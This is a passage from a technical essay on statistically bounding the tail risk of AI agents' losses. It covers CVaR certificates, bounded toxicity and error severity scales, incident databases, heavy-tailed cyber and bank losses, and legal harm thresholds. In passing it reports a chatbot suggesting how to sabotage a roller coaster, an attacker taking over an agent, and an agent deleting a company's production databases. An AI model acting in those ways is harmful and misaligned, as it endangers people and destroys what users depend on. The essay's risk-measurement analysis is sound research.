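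Extrapolating from a curve fitted to smaller losses is harder to trust for an AI agent, because its small and large losses may have different causes. Losses between $40 and $400 may come from duplicate refunds and mistyped amounts, while a loss of millions may come from an attacker taking over the agent. A curve fitted to the smaller losses then can't be used to estimate losses from attacks. The method is more convincing where one process produces both small and large losses, as when rainfall causes both minor and severe floods.

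### Are these constants easier to know than a ceiling?

For the reason given in the contamination proof, the sample cannot certify a limit on the variance or any higher moment, so the developer has arguably replaced one unknown number with another. Assuming a known moment also provides much of the conclusion before any testing. A root-mean-square loss of $1,000 limits CVaR to $4,472, and 1,000 tests lower that limit only to $1,470.

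The sceptic is right about the sample, but outside knowledge can sometimes justify a bound on a moment of the loss even when it cannot justify a maximum loss. Suppose that payments up to $1,000 need no approval. Payments from $1,000 to $10,000 must pass a check that misses one bad payment in 1,000. Payments from $10,000 to $100,000 must pass two such checks, and each further tenfold increase adds another. The checks fail independently, a task loses no more than its payment, and there is no largest payment.

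Then losses above $1,000 have a probability of at most one in a thousand, losses above $10,000 at most one in a million, and so on. Adding up the largest possible contribution from each band gives

E[X²] ≤ 1,000,000 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) ≈ 1,111,000.

The root-mean-square loss is at most $1,054, and the certificate from the developer's test results is about $1,530. The developer could not have stated a maximum loss, because the system has none.

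This argument holds only if the checks fail independently. If a single fault disables all of them once in a million tasks and costs $100 million, the root-mean-square loss rises to about $100,000, while CVaR rises by only $2,000. The second moment is therefore more sensitive to such faults than CVaR, which is what the developer wants to certify.

Past data has a similar weakness. Suppose a bank has records of 100 million comparable payments with no very large losses. At 95% confidence, $10 million losses could still occur at a rate of up to three per 100 million payments. At that rate, they would add 3 million to the average squared loss, three times the limit of 1 million that the developer wants to assume, but only $6 to CVaR.

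A lower p is easier to defend. With p = 1.5, the same unseen losses would use only about 3% of the limit behind the $1,000 figure in the earlier table, but the lowest certificate after 1,000 perfect tests rises from $1,094 to $2,882. The records would also have to come from payments handled by this agent or a very similar one, because records of human clerks would not show how often an agent fails in ways that clerks do not.

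Test results can refute a moment assumption but cannot confirm one. For example, a single loss above about $140,000 in 1,000 tasks would refute, with 95% confidence, the assumption that the root-mean-square loss is at most $1,000. This follows from applying Gaffke's lower bound to the squared losses. An assumed maximum loss is easier to refute, since any loss above it is enough.

Bates and colleagues suggest treating the coefficient of variation as a sensitivity parameter and reporting the result for a range of values. A limit on a moment can be treated the same way. With the developer's 1,000 tests, the 95% CVaR certificate is $376 plus 1.09 times whatever limit on the root-mean-square loss the reader accepts. The certificate is $1,470 for a reader who accepts a limit of $1,000, and about $5,850 for a more cautious reader who accepts no limit below $5,000.

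## What do bounded severity scores say about heavy-tailed harm?

Most studies that certify the risk of AI systems measure a loss with a fixed maximum, such as a toxicity score between 0 and 1, the fraction of correct labels that a model misses, or a rating on a scale with a few levels. Because the score cannot exceed that maximum, a CVaR certificate for it is valid, but the certificate covers only the score. To draw a conclusion about harm, we would also need to know how much harm each score represents, and the top score may cover anything from modest harm to a catastrophe.

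### Choosing instructions for a chatbot

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied these bounds to prompt writing in *Prompt Risk Control*, and believed they were the first to do so. A developer starts with several candidate system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's question. The method runs each candidate on sample questions, scores the answers, computes an upper bound on a chosen risk measure, and keeps the prompts whose bound is below a target. For quantiles and CVaR, it uses the confidence bands of Snell and colleagues and assumes that the loss has a maximum, usually 1.

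In the chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 prompts on 3,500 questions from a public Anthropic dataset. Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11.3 billion parameters, wrote the answers. Detoxify scored their toxicity, and another model scored their helpfulness. To pass, a prompt had to keep the toxicity score at or below 0.05 for at least 92.5% of answers, with 95% confidence. On held-out questions, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke this limit, but the most helpful prompt that passed stayed within it.

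The paper prints the answer at the 92.5% quantile of toxicity scores under the rejected prompt. A user asks how to sabotage a roller coaster so that everyone dies, and the chatbot makes a suggestion. Under the accepted prompt, it refuses. By the definition of a quantile, up to 7.5% of the rejected prompt's answers had a higher toxicity score than this one. The answer contains no insults or slurs, so nothing in its wording would lead a classifier of toxic language to give it the highest score.

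The experiment bounded a quantile, so the remaining 7.5% of answers could all have scored 1. Bounding CVaR instead would have required only a small allowance for the unseen part of the tail, because there were thousands of questions and the maximum score was 1. If the 5% chance of failure is split equally among the 20 prompts, the same calculation as for a perfect test shows that the ceiling of 1 adds at least 0.023 to the 92.5% CVaR certificate.

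Zollo and colleagues also bounded the median toxicity of answers to deliberately harmful questions. They had no scores for these answers, so they reweighted about 40,000 scored answers to ordinary questions to resemble the harmful ones, assuming that the same question has the same distribution of scores in both datasets. The bound without reweighting was 0.00078, slightly below the actual median of 0.00083. The reweighted bound was 0.0154, which was valid but about 19 times the actual value. The median was this low even though the questions were written to provoke harmful answers, so a developer can learn very little from it about the worst answers. Zollo and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only as good as the loss function's measurement of quality.

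### CVaR for a stream of scores

Later work moved from quantiles to CVaR but kept the bounded scores. The L-statistic method of Chen and colleagues controls the CVaR of toxicity ratings, and they consider it reasonable to assume a maximum because people usually design ratings with one. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) filters a model's answers by comparing the CVaR of the answers it keeps with that of the answers it drops, using a severity score between 0 and 1. It calls CVaR "robust to heavy tails". This description causes no problem when severity can't exceed 1, but Cont and colleagues proved the opposite for unbounded losses.

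*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that losses be independent, so they can drift or be chosen by an adversary. Its controller picks a setting λ before each round and adjusts it after each loss. The guarantee covers only losses that have already happened. After T rounds, the average of the worst 5% of them exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T.

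This guarantee involves no unseen tail, but the method still needs the range of losses in advance. An adversary can choose a loss M in the last round, after the controller has committed to its setting. That one loss makes the realised 95% CVaR at least M/(0.05 T), which is unbounded if M is.

The margin in the paper's theorems grows in proportion to the range of the losses. For losses between 0 and 1 and β = 0.95, its main terms add up to 114/√T. This is above 1, and therefore too large to be useful, until about 13,000 rounds, and it falls to 0.1 after about 1.3 million. For losses of up to $1 million, the margin is a million times as large, and reducing it to $10,000 takes about 130 million rounds. These are worst-case figures, and the controller may do much better on ordinary data. The paper tests it on toxicity scores and on a financial portfolio.

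### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents have identical results on a severity scale. Each scores 0 on 90% of tasks, 0.2 on 9%, and 1 on the remaining 1%. The 95% CVaR of the score is

(0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.2) / 0.05 = 0.36

for both. With either agent, a score of 0.2 means a loss of about $100. The label for a score of 1 is "severe financial loss". For the first agent, which keeps the books of small shops, that means $10,000. The second settles trades for a large bank, and there it means $1 billion. In dollars, the 95% CVaR is $2,080 for the first agent and about $200 million for the second.

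Testing cannot distinguish these agents, because their scores have exactly the same distribution. A million more tasks would estimate the 0.36 more precisely but still not reveal that the two losses differ by a factor of nearly 100,000.

The top category causes the problem because it merges everything above its lower edge. If every loss of at least $10,000 gets the top mark, scoring harm this way is like clipping the loss at $10,000, and test results alone cannot bound the part that clipping removes. Unlike a clipped dollar loss, a score of 1 often has no known unit.

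A toxicity score may not measure the size of a harm. Chen and colleagues describe a collection of online comments, each labelled for toxicity by up to ten people and scored by the average label. If each person votes yes or no, a score of 1 means that they all called the comment toxic, not that it was as harmful as a comment can be. Chen and colleagues also note that a sentence scoring 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in a historical study.

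### Unequal steps

CVaR is an average, so it depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose harm is rated from 0 to 4. The worst 5% of agent A's tasks are all rated 3. Among the worst 5% of agent B's tasks, 60% are rated 2 and 40% are rated 4. The CVaR of the rating is 3 for A and 2.8 for B, so B looks safer. If each step up the scale means ten times as much harm, with a 2 costing $100, a 3 costing $1,000 and a 4 costing $10,000, the CVaR of the cost is $1,000 for A and $4,060 for B, so A looks safer.

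If only the order of the ratings is meaningful, the data do not determine which agent has the higher CVaR, so neither ranking is a statistical error. The reward scores that developers use to train chatbots from human preferences have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues point out that these scores capture which answer people prefer but not by how much.

A quantile depends only on the order of the severity levels, so the rating at the 95% quantile stays the same whatever amounts of harm the levels stand for, provided that higher levels mean more harm. A developer can also convert a quantile certificate from scores to dollars. If the certified 95% quantile is a rating of 3, and no outcome rated 3 or lower costs more than $5,000, then at least 95% of tasks cost $5,000 or less. The developer needs to know the maximum cost for each level up to 3, but not for level 4.

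#### Scores as orders of magnitude

A logarithmic scale, like the one for earthquakes, can cover a wide range of harm with a small range of scores. If the score is the base-10 logarithm of the loss in dollars, a score of 3 means $1,000 and a score of 6 means $1 million. Averaging these scores averages orders of magnitude rather than dollars. Suppose half of the worst 5% of tasks cost $1 each and the other half cost $1 million each. Their average score is 3, which corresponds to a loss of $1,000, but their average loss is about $500,000.

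A logarithmic scale can even make an infinite CVaR look ordinary. Take a loss that is at least $1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−a). The 95% CVaR of its logarithm is

log₁₀(20)/a + 1/(a ln 10),

which is finite for every positive a. With a = 1.2, this is 1.4, and with a = 0.8, it is 2.2. The scores differ by less than one point. In dollars, CVaR is $73 in the first case and infinite in the second.

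### What an earthquake scale found in language models

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, used the earthquake analogy to compare how badly language models err. He put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open-weight models. Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and three human raters checked a sample of 519. A score of 0.5 or 1 marks an imprecision, while 3.5 or 4 marks a fabrication, meaning information the model invents and states confidently. An invented birthplace for a minor poet and an invented drug dose would both qualify for a 3.5 or 4.

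The number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m is roughly proportional to 10^(−bm). Wang estimated b for each model's errors. A smaller b means that a larger share of the errors are severe. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. Under human scoring, 85 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of b.

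If each extra point on the scale multiplied harm by 10^c, and the pattern continued past 4, harm would have a power-law tail with index b/c. The scale does not define c, so b alone does not determine the tail index.

| Assumed harm from each extra point | Tail index, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tail index, Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| about 3 times as much (c = 0.5) | 1.31 | 2.24 |
| 10 times as much (c = 1) | 0.66 | 1.12 |
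| 100 times as much (c = 2) | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Average harm is finite for both models, for one, or for neither, depending on the row. Wang does not claim a tail index, because "asymptotic heavy-tail claims are not available" on a bounded grid. He uses "heavy-tailed" only when higher severities become rarer more slowly than they would under an exponential curve. Of the 21 models, 17 met this standard, and a pure power law was the best fit for none.

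Merging levels also changed how the models ranked by b. Before the study, Wang set a target correlation of above 0.85 between the rankings on the original nine-level scale and a coarser one. The correlation was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. Many safety evaluations use five levels or fewer.

Another test is relevant to fitting a curve to small losses and extending it to large ones. Wang fitted the pattern to errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many errors on hard questions would score at least 3. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models, and only four were within a factor of 1.5. The slope was about right, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity.

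*ERRORQUAKE* is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its automatic scores are noisy. Two language-model judges reached 0.37 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for single human raters. Automatic and human scoring still gave similar rankings of models by b, with a correlation of 0.89 across the 15 models the human raters covered.

### Rating incidents after they happen

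Incident databases should be better evidence of harm than scores of text, because they record what AI systems did in the world, but they usually record severity as ratings too. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, each with 30 severity ratings covering direct, indirect and inferred harms of several kinds. The paper cautiously treats the ratings as ordinal, so they cannot be used to estimate a tail index in dollars or lives.

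*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tracks incidents involving autonomous vehicles by converting severity labels into weights, with a weight of 10 for "Substantial". Only three incidents had that label, and 96% were "Negligible" or "Minor", so the paper concludes that the weighted analysis has limited power to distinguish anything. The weighted total also depends heavily on the choice of 10, because a weight of 1,000 would let those three incidents dominate the trend.

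The paper recommends established injury scales such as KABCO, which American police use for road accidents. These scales would make ratings more consistent, but they also have a highest category. When investigators classify a whole crash by its worst injury, a crash with one death and a crash with fifty both get a K, for killed.

Collecting more incidents will not by itself fix the ratings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* built an index from several databases and found that AI use was growing much faster than the number of incidents. But the index mixes actual harms with attempts that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits, and each source has its own biases. According to the paper, the falling ratio of incidents to use does not show how losses are distributed.

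### How heavy are the tails of real losses?

The closest evidence measured in natural units comes from cyber incidents and from banks' operational losses, which arise from fraud, failed systems and staff mistakes. If a bank ran the payments agent, the agent's mistaken transfers would be operational losses.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) counted the personal identities lost in each data breach. Chen and Wang summarise a 2004 study in which Marco Moscadelli fitted tails to bank losses that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had collected. They also summarise later studies of cyber losses by Martin Eling and co-authors. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) analysed 60,985 losses from complaints to the French Gendarmerie. The newest study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber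 Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), searched insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations.

| What the study measured | Source | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Identities lost per data breach | Maillart and Sornette | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Bank operational losses, eight business lines | Moscadelli, in Chen and Wang | 0.7 to 1.2 |
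| Cyber losses | Eling and co-authors, in Chen and Wang | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Victims per cyber event | Henderson and colleagues | 0.74 |
| Losses in complaints to French police | Dacorogna and colleagues | 1.24 |

The mean is infinite when the tail index is 1 or less. With an index of 0.74, for example, an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds about 1.8 times as much to the mean as the range below it, and the sum grows without limit. With an index of 1.24, an event ten times as large is about 17 times as rare, so each range adds less than 60% as much as the one below it, and the sum is finite.

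Six of Moscadelli's eight business lines had an estimate below 1, but only two were significantly below it at 95% confidence. Chen and Wang refer readers to a 2006 analysis of the consequences of infinite-mean models by Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin. One consequence affects even quantile certificates. If two independent losses have the same power-law tail, their sum is about twice as likely as a single loss to exceed a very large amount, so a very high quantile of the sum is about 2^(1/a) times that of a single loss. With a = 0.7, the factor is about 2.7, so the quantile of the sum is larger than the two individual quantiles added together. A developer who certifies a high quantile for each of two such agents therefore cannot add the two certified values to bound their combined loss at the same level.

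#### The case for thinner tails

Dacorogna and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have a finite mean, which they say insurance requires. Their sample is much larger than most, but it comes from individuals and mostly small businesses outside the big cities, so it may miss the largest corporate losses.

The paper's check with a second method, the Hill estimator, is less reassuring. This standard formula, based on the largest losses, gives an index of 1.04, with a published interval from 0.73 to 1.82. That interval includes values of 1 or below, for which the mean is infinite. It is also surprisingly wide. About 3,000 losses exceed the threshold, and by the paper's formula the interval should run from roughly 1.0 to 1.1. Above the threshold of about €10,000, the fitted tail is a pure power law with index a, so CVaR is a/(a−1) times the quantile. This is about 5 times with the first estimate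 of 1.24 and 26 times with the Hill estimate.

*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that two other curves, a log-normal distribution and a power law with a cutoff, described large hacking breaches equally well. Both have finite means, though the power law's depends on the cutoff. That cutoff, at tens of billions of records, is a rare natural ceiling that does not seem absurdly distant, since breaches of over a billion records had already happened.

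*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports that 5% of losses in its data exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. The drop from the first threshold to the second corresponds to a tail index of about 0.55, and the drop from the second to the third corresponds to about 0.92. Both are below 1, where a power law has an infinite mean, but a pure power law would give the same index for both drops. The tail may be getting thinner as losses grow, as a log-normal tail does. The average loss in these data is about 160 times the median.

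#### Reporting and units

Databases can also make a tail look heavier than it is, because large losses are more likely to become public. Suppose the true tail index is 1.2, but the probability that a loss enters the database grows like the loss to the power 0.3. Over the range where this holds, the recorded losses have a tail index of about 0.9, so a loss with a finite mean looks as if it has an infinite one. The effect stops once losses are so large that all of them are recorded, but a sample may contain only a few losses of that size.

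Researchers add to the selection bias when they clean the data. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024), which uses a commercial database with 165,545 observations, removes every event without a positive recorded loss, as earlier studies did. This doesn't change the shape of the far tail, but it overstates how often an incident is expensive. The data can also have the opposite bias if companies don't disclose their largest losses.

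Henderson and colleagues counted victims instead of dollars because insurance claims don't show losses below the deductible or above the policy limit. They describe insured losses as economic losses passed through a "clipping" function. The victim count agreed reasonably well with known costs, since all four events in their data that an earlier study had classed as economic catastrophes were among the ten with the most victims.

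The index of 0.74 is thus for the number of victims. It applies to dollars only if total cost grows in proportion to that number. The paper cites research showing that the cost per record falls in larger data breaches. If total cost grew like the number of victims to the power 0.7, the index for dollars would be 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, and the mean would be finite. Whether the mean is finite therefore depends on how one unit is converted to another, as it did for the error scale.

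Henderson and colleagues estimate from their fitted power law that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would happen about once in 206 years. They equate such an event with a loss of $200 billion. When they resampled the data, the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate was 621 years. They could not rule out a log-normal tail or a gradual cutoff, and chose the pure power law to study the worst case. They think it may be too pessimistic because people react to disasters, as when companies not yet hit by the 2017 NotPetya attack switched off their computers.

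For AI systems, the heavy tail is still mostly an assumption. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) assumes a Pareto-like tail in its main theorem. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts with a known distribution for a similar non-AI system, such as a mechanical warehouse picker, and mixes in a heavy-tailed loss with a small probability ε. The impossibility proof uses the same contamination, but here it serves as a model of AI risk. The paper suggests that experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail until there are enough incidents to adjust them. Their judgment may be sensible, but a certificate based on these choices is only as reliable as that judgment.

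### Legal thresholds have no top

Laws on catastrophic AI harm set a minimum size but no maximum. Under California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in the law. The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower threshold for a serious incident, where the death of one person is enough. An accident that kills 51 people meets both thresholds, and so does one that kills 5 million.

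Such a threshold is easier to certify from a test sample than CVaR, because each outcome either crosses it or does not. If none of 1,000 independent test tasks crosses it, a developer can state with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of tasks will cross it, without assuming anything about the largest harm. But that is a very weak limit on catastrophes, because an agent that handles a million tasks a year could cause almost 3,000 of them and still be consistent with the certificate. Lowering the limit to one a year takes about 3 million tests with no crossing, and the certificate would still cover only how often the threshold is crossed.

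The tests must also be able to show the harm. An agent's actions in a simulated hospital or bank don't kill anyone or lose real money, so a tester has to judge what they would have caused in a real one. That judgment has to account for conditions outside the sandbox, such as whether a backup exists. An agent that deletes a database in a sandbox gets the worst mark, and the tester restores the sandbox in minutes. But PocketOS had no recent backup to restore after the deletion of its production databases in April 2026, described earlier.

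The same action would have done little harm at a company with a recent backup that the agent couldn't reach, but it could have endangered patients at a hospital network. A tester who scores only the agent's action gives all three cases the same score, because the cases differ in the systems around the agent and the people who depend on them.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 sandbox tasks and none ends in a deletion. The developer can then certify that at most 0.3% of similar tasks would end in one. If a customer would lose at most $5 million from a deletion, the average cost of deletions is at most about $15,000 per task. If the customer could lose up to $500 million, that limit rises to $1.5 million. Both limits rely on the same test results and the same maximum score of 1. The developer has to get the maximum losses from the customers, who may not know them either.
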